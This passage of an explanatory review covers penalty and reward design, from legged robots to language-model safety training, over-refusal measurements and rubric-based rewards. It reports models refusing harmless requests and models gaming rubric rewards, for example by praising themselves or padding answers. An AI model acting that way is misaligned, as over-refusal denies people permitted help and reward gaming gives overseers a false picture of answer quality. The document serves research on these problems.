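Legged robots are a clear practical example of penalties spread over many behaviours. In *FT-WBC* (2026), a walking robot is rewarded with weights of 1.0 for following the commanded speed and 0.5 for turning as instructed, while its penalties have weights such as 0.02, 0.001 and 0.0001. Designers also mix small penalties with very large ones. For a humanoid robot, *Bridging the Gap* (2026) uses a penalty of 200 for ending an episode early and a penalty weight of 0.00000015 on knee and ankle torque.

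Even a tiny weight can produce a large penalty, because weights depend on units. For some four-legged robots, *Bridging the Gap* uses a weight of 0.0002 on the sum of squared joint torques. If each of 12 joints exerts 20 newton-metres, the penalty is 0.96, compared with a maximum reward of 1.5 for following the commanded speed.

Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, count between 6 and 14 reward terms in five earlier walking controllers and say that tuning often takes several months. They kept only three terms, for following commands, using little torque and moving smoothly, and replaced the rest with 11 limits on things such as joint angles, foot slippage and the pattern of steps. They trained seven robots weighing from 11 to 135 kilograms and changed only one reward coefficient between robots, though they also adjusted some limits to each robot's size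 and shape.

For comparison, the researchers tuned a conventional reward with 12 terms for Raibo, a four-legged robot. Raibo followed commands more accurately when trained with this reward than with limits, with an error of 0.36 compared with 0.50. The gap came mainly from the shape of the reward for following commands. When the researchers used the same exponential shape in both designs and retuned the coefficients, the error with limits fell to 0.37. On the robot they were tuned for, the small penalties therefore worked about as well as the limits.

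The designs differed more when the researchers moved them to Anymal C, a robot twice as heavy with differently shaped legs. They kept the same coefficients, except for an automatic correction to the torque term for the robot's weight. With the 12-term design, the robot followed commands poorly and held its joints far from their normal positions. The penalty for unusual joint positions had become too small relative to the other terms. The design with limits transferred better, because a limit on a joint angle means the same thing on any robot. With the exponential reward, however, its error was still higher on Anymal C (0.55) than on Raibo (0.37).

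Kim and colleagues also ran a small tuning exercise that shows how penalties affect one another. A robot had learned to walk forward, but it bumped its body, slipped and did not use the trotting gait the designers wanted. They added a penalty for each fault in turn and adjusted it until the result was acceptable.

| Penalties or limits in force | Reward for speed | Body contact | Foot slippage (m/s) | Departure from trot |
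|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.32 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| Contact 100 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 2.10 | 0.50 |
| Contact 10,000 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 1.23 | 0.49 |
| Contact 10,000, slippage 10,000 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Contact 10,000, slippage 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Contact 10,000, slippage 1,000, trot 10,000 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Limits on all three | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

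The first contact penalty in the table nearly eliminated body contact but almost doubled foot slippage. The heavier slippage penalty fixed the slipping but reduced speed, so the researchers lowered the penalty. The trotting penalty then made slippage slightly worse again. The process took nine rounds with penalties and three with limits.

Limits had side effects too. Limiting body contact alone raised slippage from 1.10 to 1.44, and adding the next limit corrected this. The exercise also covered only one scenario, and its coefficients changed by factors of ten or a hundred, so a finer search might have found better penalties.

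Eleven limits need not exert eleven times the pressure of one. Kim and colleagues use a logarithmic barrier, which adds log(dₖ − Cₖ)/t to the objective for every limit, where Cₖ is the cost, dₖ the limit and t a constant. The pressure to reduce a cost is therefore

1 / (t · (dₖ − Cₖ))

With t = 100, the pressure is 0.01 when the robot is a full unit below a limit and 1 when it is 0.01 below, so limits that the robot meets comfortably have almost no effect. With t = 10, the pressure is ten times as strong at every distance. At this setting, the robot stayed much further inside its limits than it needed to and followed commands less well, which shows that many mild pressures can together distort a policy.

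The barrier works only when the robot is within every limit, and an untrained robot usually breaks some of them. At each update, the method therefore loosens any broken limit so that it sits slightly above the robot's current level, then tightens it as the robot improves.

### Penalty weights that adapt during training

Another way to avoid tuning is to keep ordinary penalties but recalculate their weights as the robot learns. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, do this with a method called ROGER. It compares a cautious estimate of each penalised quantity Rᵢ, such as how far the robot leans, with a threshold τᵢ:

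Δ = min(1, (R₁/τ₁)² + … + (Rₙ/τₙ)²)

The task reward gets a weight of 1 − Δ, and the penalties share the rest in proportion to their terms in the sum. If a robot leans sideways at half the threshold and does not tilt forwards or backwards, Δ is 0.25 and the task keeps 75% of the weight. At the threshold, the task has no weight and the robot is trained only to reduce the lean.

In simulation, a 60-kilogram four-legged robot trained with ROGER reached 0.6 metres per second. It reached about 0.3 with fixed penalties chosen by grid search, and also with CRPO, a method that reduces only the penalties whenever the robot breaks a limit. The paper reports a 50% improvement, although these speeds imply a doubling. A robot trained for speed alone was no faster than the one trained with ROGER, so the adaptive penalties did not measurably slow the robot. The speed-only robot leaned by more than 30 degrees,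 while the one trained with ROGER exceeded its threshold of roughly 10 degrees once in 50,000 steps.

A real robot of the same weight completed all five training trials without falling, each in about an hour. It reached 0.3 metres per second, which matched the simulated robot's speed at the same stage of training.

A second experiment, on a simulated one-legged hopper, comes closer to testing the effect of adding a penalty. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong trained it with a torque penalty, a leaning penalty or both. Each penalty reduced its own behaviour about as much alone as in combination. When used alone, it left the other behaviour near its level under the standard reward, so the two penalties apparently did not affect each other. With both, the hopper travelled 20% further than under the standard reward and used 57% less torque, although ROGER could not guarantee that it would never fall.

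The formula may not work well with more than the two penalties used in each of these experiments. If each of ten behaviours is at a third of its threshold, the sum is 10/9, so Δ is 1 and the task gets no weight, even though the robot is well within every limit. A designer with many penalties would have to loosen the thresholds or change the formula.

### When avoiding one bad act leads to a worse one

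An agent that avoids one bad act has to do something else, which may be worse. Suppose the delivery robot loses 0.1 points per step and can reach a house in three ways. The shortest route crosses a lawn, a route through a playground takes 5 more steps, and the road takes 30 more. A penalty of 2 on the lawn alone sends the robot through the playground. If the designer adds an equal penalty for the playground, the robot returns to the lawn. On days when a fence closes the lawn, it still goes through the playground, and it takes the road instead only if the playground penalty is more than 2.5.

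*Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Leahy, Mann and Serlin, 2023) derives penalties that always make an agent choose the lesser offence. It ranks bad acts by severity and makes the penalty at each level C times the penalty at the level below. C must be at least the number of steps in the longest detour the agent could need to avoid a bad area.

If an ordinary step loses 0.1 points and C is 30, a step into an undesirable area loses 3 points and a step into a forbidden area loses 90. A detour has at most 30 steps, so it loses at most 90 points even if every step is in an undesirable area. A single forbidden step also loses 90 points, and the other steps in the journey add to that loss. The penalty for stopping in the wrong place, which is meant to deter early endings, is 90 points in the mildest case and 2,700 in the worst.

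Under this ranking, no number of lesser offences can outweigh a worse one, whereas with penalties proportional to harm, many small harms can add up to more than a large one. The ranking suits a designer who wants the robot to avoid the playground whenever another route exists, however many lawns it has to cross.

The penalties grow quickly with the number of levels. With C = 100, the first three levels carry penalties of 10, 1,000 and 100,000 points. Leahy and colleagues found in experiments that the penalties made it harder for training to settle on a policy, partly because early rewards were so negative. They introduced the penalties only after the agent could reach its goals, and they note that a smaller C is often enough in practice. Their proofs assume that every action has a predictable result.

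Even correctly ordered penalties can conflict when a designer combines policies that learned different prohibitions separately. If no route satisfies both policies, the agent may go back and forth forever. Leahy and colleagues can guarantee good behaviour in such cases only under extra conditions, such as training one policy on all the prohibitions together.

### One multiplier or one for every situation

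Instead of applying the same penalty everywhere, a designer can also penalise a behaviour more heavily in some situations than in others. Whether this helps depends on whether the limit applies to the average across situations or to each situation separately.

Suppose the delivery robot causes five incidents a day on a quiet street and five on a busy one. Avoiding x incidents on the quiet street loses x²/20 deliveries, and avoiding y on the busy street loses y²/2. If the designer wants at most five incidents in total, a single multiplier of about 0.45 meets this limit with the smallest loss of deliveries. The robot avoids almost all the incidents on the quiet street, where avoiding them loses fewer deliveries, and about 4.5 remain on the busy one.

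If the designer instead wants at most two incidents on each street, no single multiplier fits both, because the busy street needs a multiplier of 3 and the quiet street only 0.3. A multiplier of 3 on both would make the robot avoid all five incidents on the quiet street, losing 1.25 deliveries there instead of 0.45. A multiplier of 0.3 on both would leave 4.7 incidents on the busy street.

A robot moving through continuous space can be in infinitely many states, so it cannot store a multiplier for each. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network that takes the robot's current state and outputs a multiplier for it. Earlier networks of this kind were unstable because their multipliers lagged behind changes in the policy, as single multipliers do, and each error spread to similar states. Such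 a network could penalise safe places near a hazard, or lose the right penalty for a hazard while learning about other states.

The new method, ALaM, calculates a target for the multiplier in each state x and trains the network to match it:

target(x) = max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x))

F(x) is the expected future cost from that state, minus any amount the designer tolerates, and ρ controls the size of the correction. The method also adds a quadratic penalty for violations, which takes effect immediately, while the multipliers are still adjusting. In an ablation, replacing the targets with the usual gradient updates made training less steady and the final policies worse.

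Zhang and colleagues compared several methods on eight simulated driving, navigation and running tasks. A single multiplier and an earlier multiplier network both oscillated during training. In the tasks where a robot presses buttons among hazards, the single multiplier allowed severe violations, while the earlier network made the robot too cautious. ALaM had the best overall balance of return and safety. Since ALaM and the earlier network both had a separate multiplier for every state, most of ALaM's gain probably came from more stable training.

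The multipliers that ALaM learned also made physical sense, rising around an obstacle as the robot moved faster and needed more room to brake. At high speed, the earlier network gave nearly the same high multiplier everywhere, so it effectively applied a single penalty. The proof that ALaM finds the best safe policy assumes that the return and costs have a convenient curved shape and that the network can represent any multiplier exactly. Neither assumption holds in general for neural-network policies.

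## What does a heavy penalty on harm do to a language model?

A language model can do harm in many ways, from insulting people to explaining how to make weapons. Developers often combine these harms into one score and penalise it, which is the closest thing in language-model training to a concentrated penalty. If the penalty is too heavy, the model can keep its harm score low by refusing to help. This over-refusal resembles the inaction trap, except that the model may refuse only requests that look risky.

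### Turning harm into a number

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that much later work builds on. Crowdworkers label each answer as safe if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, and as unsafe otherwise. They also compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harm. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness.

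Two models learn from these judgments. The reward model gives each answer a helpfulness score R, fitted so that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

An answer that scores one point higher than another therefore has a 73% chance of being preferred. The cost model uses the same formula to score which answer is more harmful. Comparisons alone can't show where harm begins, because adding 5 to every score wouldn't change any comparison. So the cost model also learns from the safety labels to score unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it.

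Crowdworkers found it easier to judge helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, but only 62% when they had to give one overall preference.

With a single cost, the designer can't choose a coefficient for each kind of harm. An answer that is both insulting and a breach of privacy gets the same "unsafe" label as one that is only insulting. The cost model can still score the first answer as worse, but only if it learns to from the crowdworkers' comparisons.

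### An adaptive multiplier against seven fixed weights

Ideally, every answer would have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to enforce during training, so they limited the average cost instead and used a Lagrange multiplier to meet the limit.

The researchers trained Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot from 2023, in three rounds. In each round they collected new answers and judgments, retrained the reward and cost models, and then trained the chatbot. From the second round on, they also searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers. Harmful answers on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The chatbot also became more helpful. Based on human evaluations, its helpfulness rose 364 points on the Elo scale used in chess, equivalent to winning about 89% of comparisons with the original. A large reduction in harm therefore did not require a loss of helpfulness,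 although Alpaca-7B had a lot of room to improve on both.

Dai and colleagues also trained models on R − νC, with the weight ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100, and had GPT-4 compare their answers with the original chatbot's. Weights of 0.01 and 0.5 favored helpfulness too much over safety, while weights of 5, 10 and 100 did the reverse. The models trained with weights of 1 and 2 were better balanced but still improved less than the one trained with the adaptive multiplier.

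Heavy weights may hurt helpfulness partly because this penalty keeps rewarding caution even after an answer is harmless. With a weight of 10, lowering the cost of a harmless answer from −2 to −4 adds 20 points to the reward, as much as lowering the cost of a harmful one from 1 to −1. If the cost model gives vague answers and refusals the lowest costs, training pushes the language model towards them even when the question is innocent.

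When training includes a KL term, a fixed weight equal to the final multiplier has the same best policy as the limit, so the experiment does not prove that fixed weights are worse in general. The adaptive method may have done better because none of the seven fixed weights was close to the final multiplier, or because changing the weight during training helped the model learn.

### A fixed penalty above a threshold

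Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue for a hinge penalty with a fixed coefficient, charged only when the average cost is over the limit. Their objective is

maximise R̄ − λ · max(0, C̄ − d)

where R̄ is the average reward, C̄ the average cost and d the limit. They prove that if rewards never exceed R_max in size, a coefficient of at least R_max/ε keeps the best policy's average cost within ε of the limit. With rewards up to 10 and a tolerance of 0.1, λ has to be 100. The proof takes for granted that the average reward is not negative. If it can be as low as −10, λ has to be 200.

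They also replaced the cost model with one that gives the probability that an answer is unsafe. They trained it only on labels, not on comparisons. Its 2,500 training examples include safe answers with alarming words and unsafe answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Annotators labelled an answer unsafe if it could help a wrongdoer, whatever the user's apparent intention.

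Pandit and colleagues found that the Safe RLHF cost model reacted to words more than to meaning. It gave a refusal that called social engineering dangerous and unethical a score of 0.70, well within the unsafe range. On 1,000 answers from Safe RLHF's own test data, it marked 422 of the 466 safe answers as unsafe. The new cost model, trained for this test on the same data as the old one, marked only 22 of them as unsafe. However, it missed 8 of the 534 unsafe answers, while the old model missed none. The old model's accuracy was therefore 58%, whereas Dai and colleagues reported between 84% and 96%. The two teams may have used different versions of the model or different thresholds.

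Pandit and colleagues attribute the errors to the comparisons between answers. Five answers to one prompt produce ten pairs but only five labels, and they calculate that the pairs can then raise a safe answer's cost to 0.1, where any cost above zero counts as unsafe. But in the training formula that Dai and colleagues published, every pair also includes the labels of both its answers, so the labels carry more weight as the number of pairs grows. If the answer's label counts once for each comparison, the same calculation gives a cost of −0.45, which is safe, so the errors probably have another cause.

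The researchers trained a chatbot with each combination of cost model and penalty and had people judge the answers, so they could separate the effects of the two.

| Cost model | Penalty | Safe answers | Safe and helpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed hinge | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| Certifiable Safe-RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
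| Certifiable Safe-RLHF | Fixed hinge | 93.6% | 90.3% |

Changing only the penalty to a hinge raised the share of safe answers by about 6 percentage points, and changing only the cost model raised it by 11. Changing both raised it by 30. The better measure of harm therefore helped more than the hinge did, but the hinge helped more when combined with the better measure. The test prompts came from the researchers' own collection, which may favour a cost model trained on similar material.

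Other comparisons show a smaller advantage. On 1,172 prompts, people preferred the new chatbot's answers over those from Safe RLHF 54% of the time for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness, counting ties as half. Against the stepwise method of Wachi and colleagues, the figures were 60% and 52%. On 120 new jailbreak prompts, 106 of the new chatbot's answers were safe, compared with 22 of Safe RLHF's. However, the new cost model scored these jailbreak answers, and the new chatbot had been trained to satisfy that model.

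The researchers tested for over-refusal with XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 harmful ones. The new cost model rated 225 of the Safe RLHF chatbot's answers to the harmless prompts as correct, while the old one rated only 18 as correct. People judged 221 of those answers correct, and 225 of the new chatbot's. Over-refusal was therefore at most about 12% for the Safe RLHF chatbot and 10% for the new one, so the old cost model's mistakes had not made its chatbot refuse many more harmless requests. The new chatbot correctly refused 191 of the harmful prompts, and the Safe RLHF chatbot 179.

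A fixed penalty can still be too heavy. With λ at 30, every answer was safe according to the new cost model, but many had low helpfulness scores. With a multiplier that varied between 3 and 10, answers were more helpful, but many responses to jailbreaks remained unsafe. A large hinge coefficient amplifies training noise, which may explain the loss of helpfulness. The experiment changed both the size and the form of the penalty, so it can't show which form is better at the same strength.

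Pandit and colleagues object that adaptive multipliers lack firm guarantees. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) has since proved that two adaptive methods converge, at known rates, to the best policy that stays within the limits. These proofs weaken the theoretical case for a fixed penalty but do not show which method works better on a large model.

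### How very safe answers pay for unsafe ones

Both Safe RLHF and Certifiable Safe-RLHF limit the average cost, so a model can offset harmful answers with very safe ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 90 answers about cooking, each with a cost of −2, and 10 that explain how to build weapons, each with a cost of 18. The average cost is zero, so the chatbot meets a limit of zero.

Restricting costs to between 0 and 1 reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If safe answers have a cost of 0.05, unsafe ones have a cost of 0.95, and the limit on the average cost is 0.5, half of all answers can be unsafe. Lowering the limit to 0.1 reduces that share to about 5.6%.

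Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, deal with a different weakness, which is that a model may seem to meet the limit only because of a lucky sample. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside before training. It then trains the model under a deliberately pessimistic limit and tests it on the prompts it set aside. From m test answers, it calculates an upper bound on the true average cost:

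upper bound = average cost + t · (standard deviation) / √m

where t depends on how much confidence the developer wants. If the bound is above zero, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model, and the developer can keep using the old one.

In the cooking and weapons example, with 1,000 test answers and 95% confidence, the largest share of weapons answers that could pass the test falls from 10% to about 8.5%. HC-RLHF makes it unlikely that the average cost is over the limit, but safe answers can still offset unsafe ones. The guarantee also depends on the cost model, which HC-RLHF trains only on comparisons, so the model's zero point does not mark the boundary between safe and unsafe answers.

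A limit for each prompt would stop the cooking answers from paying for the weapons answers. It would still allow the chatbot to refuse a weapons request half the time, at a cost of −18, and to answer it the other half, at a cost of 18. To prevent that, the designer has to charge each answer separately:

penalty on answer y = λ · max(0, C(y) − d)

With λ at 1 and a limit of zero, each of the ten weapons answers now incurs an 18-point penalty, regardless of the other 90. Making a harmless answer more cautious doesn't raise its score, which removes one incentive for over-refusal.

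Pandit and colleagues kept the average in training because they thought a strict limit on every possible answer would make training brittle. After training, they penalize each answer separately. The chatbot writes ten answers to a prompt, and a program picks the one with the highest reward minus penalty. If at least one answer is within the limit, a large enough λ guarantees that the chosen answer exceeds it only slightly, if at all, according to the cost model. On 80 prompts, a human expert judged 76 of the chosen answers safe and 73 both safe and helpful. When the Safe RLHF chatbot wrote the answers, the figures were 49 and 44. Generating more answers does not always help, because it also gives the program more chances to pick one that the cost model has wrongly scored as safe.

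Other researchers are tightening the limits in different ways. The 2026 paper by Chittepu and colleagues on choosing multipliers describes a method, RAD, that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of only its average. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy run during training to meet the harm limits, including the slightly altered versions that the method tries in order to collect feedback.

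### Penalties that depend on severity

Models that learn when to refuse often judge the request instead of the answer. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o3 for the wiring and current needed to ignite a firework compound from a distance, and it gave full instructions. It refused when they asked for the same information in words that sounded more like a plan to set something off.

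Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, scores only the final answer. One model rates its helpfulness h from 0 to 1, and another rates its safety s, with 1 for an answer that follows the rules, 0 for a severe violation and values in between for minor ones. The reward is

r = h · s

Multiplying the helpfulness score h by the safety score s is the same as subtracting a penalty of h(1 − s) from h. The penalty grows with severity but can never exceed h, so the reward never falls below zero. Safe alternatives also count as helpful, so a refusal that explains the risks and suggests a legal option earns more than a bare refusal.

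The cap on the penalty matters most when the safety rating is unreliable. Suppose a general overview of a sensitive topic scores 0.6 for helpfulness and a bare refusal scores 0.1. The overview is safe, but the rater mistakes it for a severe violation 10% of the time. Multiplying helpfulness by the safety rating gives the overview an average reward of 0.54, so the model learns to offer it. If a severe violation instead subtracts 10 from the reward, the overview's average reward is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, and the model earns more by refusing.

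The cap also gives a higher average reward to dangerous answers that the rater sometimes misses. If full instructions have a helpfulness of 1 and the rater wrongly passes them 70% of the time, they earn 0.7 on average, more than the overview. With the subtracted penalty, they would average −2.

Yuan and colleagues compared two otherwise similar models, one given the new training and the other refusal training, on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The new training made answers safer when a request could have either a good or a bad purpose, and about as safe otherwise. Safe answers to malicious requests scored more than one point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale, with the model offering warnings and alternatives instead of a flat refusal. Safe answers to other requests became only slightly more helpful. Safety fell slightly on malicious requests about illegal activity,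 which the researchers attribute to extra failures that were probably less severe.

Human reviewers who did not see OpenAI's rules agreed with the general pattern. They judged 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the model with refusal training. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The share of clearly unsafe answers fell by a third.

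The remaining failures were also milder. On 620 prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 was a more capable model with different training data, so the new reward may not explain the whole difference. In the controlled comparison, the model with the new training was as safe on these prompts as the other model and scored about half a point higher on helpfulness.

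These results support milder penalties for milder harms, combined with credit for safe alternatives. They don't show how much each part contributed, because the new method also changed the example answers used to train the model before reinforcement learning.

### Over-refusal in 2026

Outside tests in 2026 found very high refusal rates in some models. *RefusalBench* (2026) uses biology research prompts, including a group of harmless ones. *BioFirewall* (2026) asks models to screen biological sequences, half of them stand-ins for toxins and half harmless. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) includes RareBench, a test of diagnosing rare diseases. *GlobeBench* (2026) has models simulate environments such as games and code in text.

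| Test | Model | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| *RefusalBench*, harmless prompts | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% |
| *RefusalBench*, harmless prompts | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.7% |
| *BioFirewall*, harmless sequences | Claude Sonnet 5 | 37% |
| *BioFirewall*, harmless sequences | Claude Opus 4.8 | 18% |
| *BioFirewall*, harmless sequences | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% |
| RareBench | Claude Fable 5 | 99.4% |
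| RareBench | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% |
| *GlobeBench* | Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.4% |
| *GlobeBench* | Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.9% |

The harmless group in RefusalBench has only 12 prompts, each tried five times, so its percentages are rough. In GlobeBench, all 3,696 refusals by providers came from four Claude models among the 20 tested.

Many of these refusals come from separate safety filters, not from a penalty in training. On RareBench, such a filter blocked Claude Fable 5's answers before the model wrote anything. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the two have identical weights, but Fable 5.1 has stricter filters for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, while Fable 5.1's filters still block some harmless uses. These filters don't distort the policy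 because they leave the model unchanged, but a user whose question is blocked is no better off than if the model had refused.

Anthropic's tests come closer to measuring the effect of training. *Section 8*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives an over-refusal rate of 0.06%, compared with 0.71% for Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also gave harmless answers to fewer harmful requests (97.84% against 99.27%), mainly because it did worse on questions about illegal drugs. But Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 had both a high rate of harmless answers and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. The tests don't reveal what penalties the developers used, so they can't show whether heavier penalties caused more refusals.

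Developers have loosened some safeguards and tightened others. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, while still blocking work in areas such as virology and toxicology. OpenAI tightened GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards to block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before, and acknowledged that this can get in the way of harmless users. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra itself to refuse more requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk, so that it doesn't have to refuse more requests from everyone else.

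## What happens when a language model is scored on many criteria?

A designer who uses a single harm score has one coefficient to set. Many developers now instead score each answer against a rubric, a checklist that can have dozens of criteria. A second language model, called the judge, decides which criteria the answer meets. DeepMind used a similar method in 2022, when it trained its chatbot Sparrow with a list of rules that human raters checked one at a time. In 2024, OpenAI researchers described rule-based rewards, in which a language model does the checking. Starting in 2025, researchers trained models on rubrics written separately for each question, mostly in subjects such as medicine, where no program can check the answer.

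The designer still has to turn the judge's verdicts into one reward. How they do this can matter more than the weights they choose.

### Four ways to combine a checklist

The usual method is a weighted sum, which Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write as

reward = (w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

where sᵢ is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 otherwise. For faults, the version in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the answer credit for avoiding each one. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so every new criterion shrinks the others. On a list of 30 equally weighted criteria, each failure loses about 0.03 points, which makes a long rubric an extreme case of spread penalties.

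A designer can instead set a separate limit for each criterion, with its own Lagrange multiplier. In a third method, overall judgment, the judge reads the whole list of criteria and gives the answer a single mark, for example from 1 to 10.

The last method is a veto, in which one serious failure cancels all credit. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the weighted sum by a score of 0 or 1 for each forbidden behaviour, so any violation reduces the reward to zero. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, gives partial credit for good points but cancels it if the judge confirms a listed pitfall. For GPT-5, OpenAI multiplies helpfulness by safety, which is a graduated version of the same idea.

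A veto and a weighted sum can rank the same two answers differently. Suppose a parent asks what to do about a child's fever. The rubric gives a weight of 1 to each of five useful points and a weight of 2 to one fault, recommending aspirin, which can be dangerous for children. Answer A is short and safe, while answer B is thorough but recommends aspirin.

| Answer | Useful points | Recommends aspirin | Weighted sum | Weighted sum with a veto |
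|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 5 | No | 4/7 = 0.57 | 0.57 |
| B | 5 of 5 | Yes | 5/7 = 0.71 | 0 |

The sum puts A first only if the weight on aspirin is more than 3, because B makes three more useful points. If the rubric had 25 useful points and B made all of them, the weight would have to be more than 23. Longer rubrics therefore need heavier penalties to give the same protection, whereas a veto works for a rubric of any length.

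A veto also increases the effect of the judge's mistakes on the reward. If the judge wrongly sees a recommendation of aspirin in 10% of perfect answers, their average reward falls by 0.1 with the veto and by only 0.03 with the sum. If every answer in a group triggers the veto, all the rewards are zero, so the group provides no learning signal for group-relative training.

### Early results with rubrics

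Gunjal and colleagues compared the weighted sum with an overall judgment. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical questions and tested it on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Their rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, with weights of 1 for essential points, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding pitfalls. Training with the overall judgment worked best, producing HealthBench scores up to 31% higher than those from training with a judge that had no rubric. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that fixed weights give the designer more control but can be brittle and hard to tune.

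They also removed parts of the rubric to see which mattered. With all the criteria, the trained model scored 37.2% on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. With only the essential criteria it scored 34.9%, so the longer list helped. Removing the pitfalls left the score at 37.2%, and removing the importance labels raised it slightly, to 38.8%. The pitfalls may have had no effect because a language model wrote them in advance and they didn't cover the mistakes the trained model actually made.

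In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) added a veto after the model learned, in early training runs, to exploit particular criteria without giving better answers. They studied the answers with suspiciously high rewards and built a filter that gave zero to any answer that praised the user's question or praised itself. They report that this prevented sudden spikes in reward and let them train for longer, but they give no scores for otherwise identical runs with and without the veto.

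The full method used more than 10,000 rubrics and about 5,000 training examples. It raised the average score of Qwen3-30B-A3B from 65.3 to 70.5 on seven tests of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction following. Adding rubrics indiscriminately brought only marginal gains.

Training on some rubrics also lowered scores on others. When Huang and colleagues trained the model only on creativity and empathy, its scores on two tests of following instructions fell by about 6 points each. Training it only on following instructions lowered its score on a test of emotional intelligence by 2.2 points. They therefore trained in stages, starting with strict instructions and adding the creative tasks later. Even then, the model's score on one of the instruction tests ended 1.9 points below where it started.

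### The same criteria, combined differently

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes closest to the missing experiment for language models, because it keeps the criteria and their total weight fixed and changes only how they combine. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with rubrics of 20 to 30 criteria. One version of the reward was the usual weighted sum. Another version sorted the same criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies or deciding where to send the patient, and an answer earned a group's weight only if it met every criterion in the group.

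Grouping makes a single failure more expensive when the rest of the answer is good. Suppose 24 equal criteria form four groups of six. With a sum, each criterion is worth 1/24 of the reward, or 0.042. With groups, meeting one more criterion earns 0.25 if the answer already meets the other five in its group, and nothing otherwise. If the model meets each of the other five independently with probability p, the expected gain is

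0.25 · p⁵

This is 0.148 when p is 0.9 but only 0.008 when p is 0.5. The model gains little from collecting easy points in a group it usually fails.

The researchers measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of physicians' criteria that were not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. The figures are averages over three training runs, except those for the untrained model.

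| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Overall judgment on the same criteria | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

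The weighted sum raised coverage but more than halved appropriateness. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the model trained on it replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness and also improved coverage. An overall judgment did slightly better. Sums and alternatives ranked in the same order with the larger Qwen3-8B, and a judge from another company also rated the model trained on the weighted sum lowest of the four trained versions.

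Tripling the weight of the critical criteria made no difference. They were 13.5% of the list, so if all the criteria had started with equal weight, the critical ones would still have held less than 40% of the total after tripling. As in the aspirin example, points from other criteria could make up for missing the critical ones.

To see what each reward encouraged, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions. On a scale of 0 to 100, mentioning a relevant item without discussing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as harmless rewording could change it. When the criteria were grouped, mentioning an item without discussing it no longer raised the reward.

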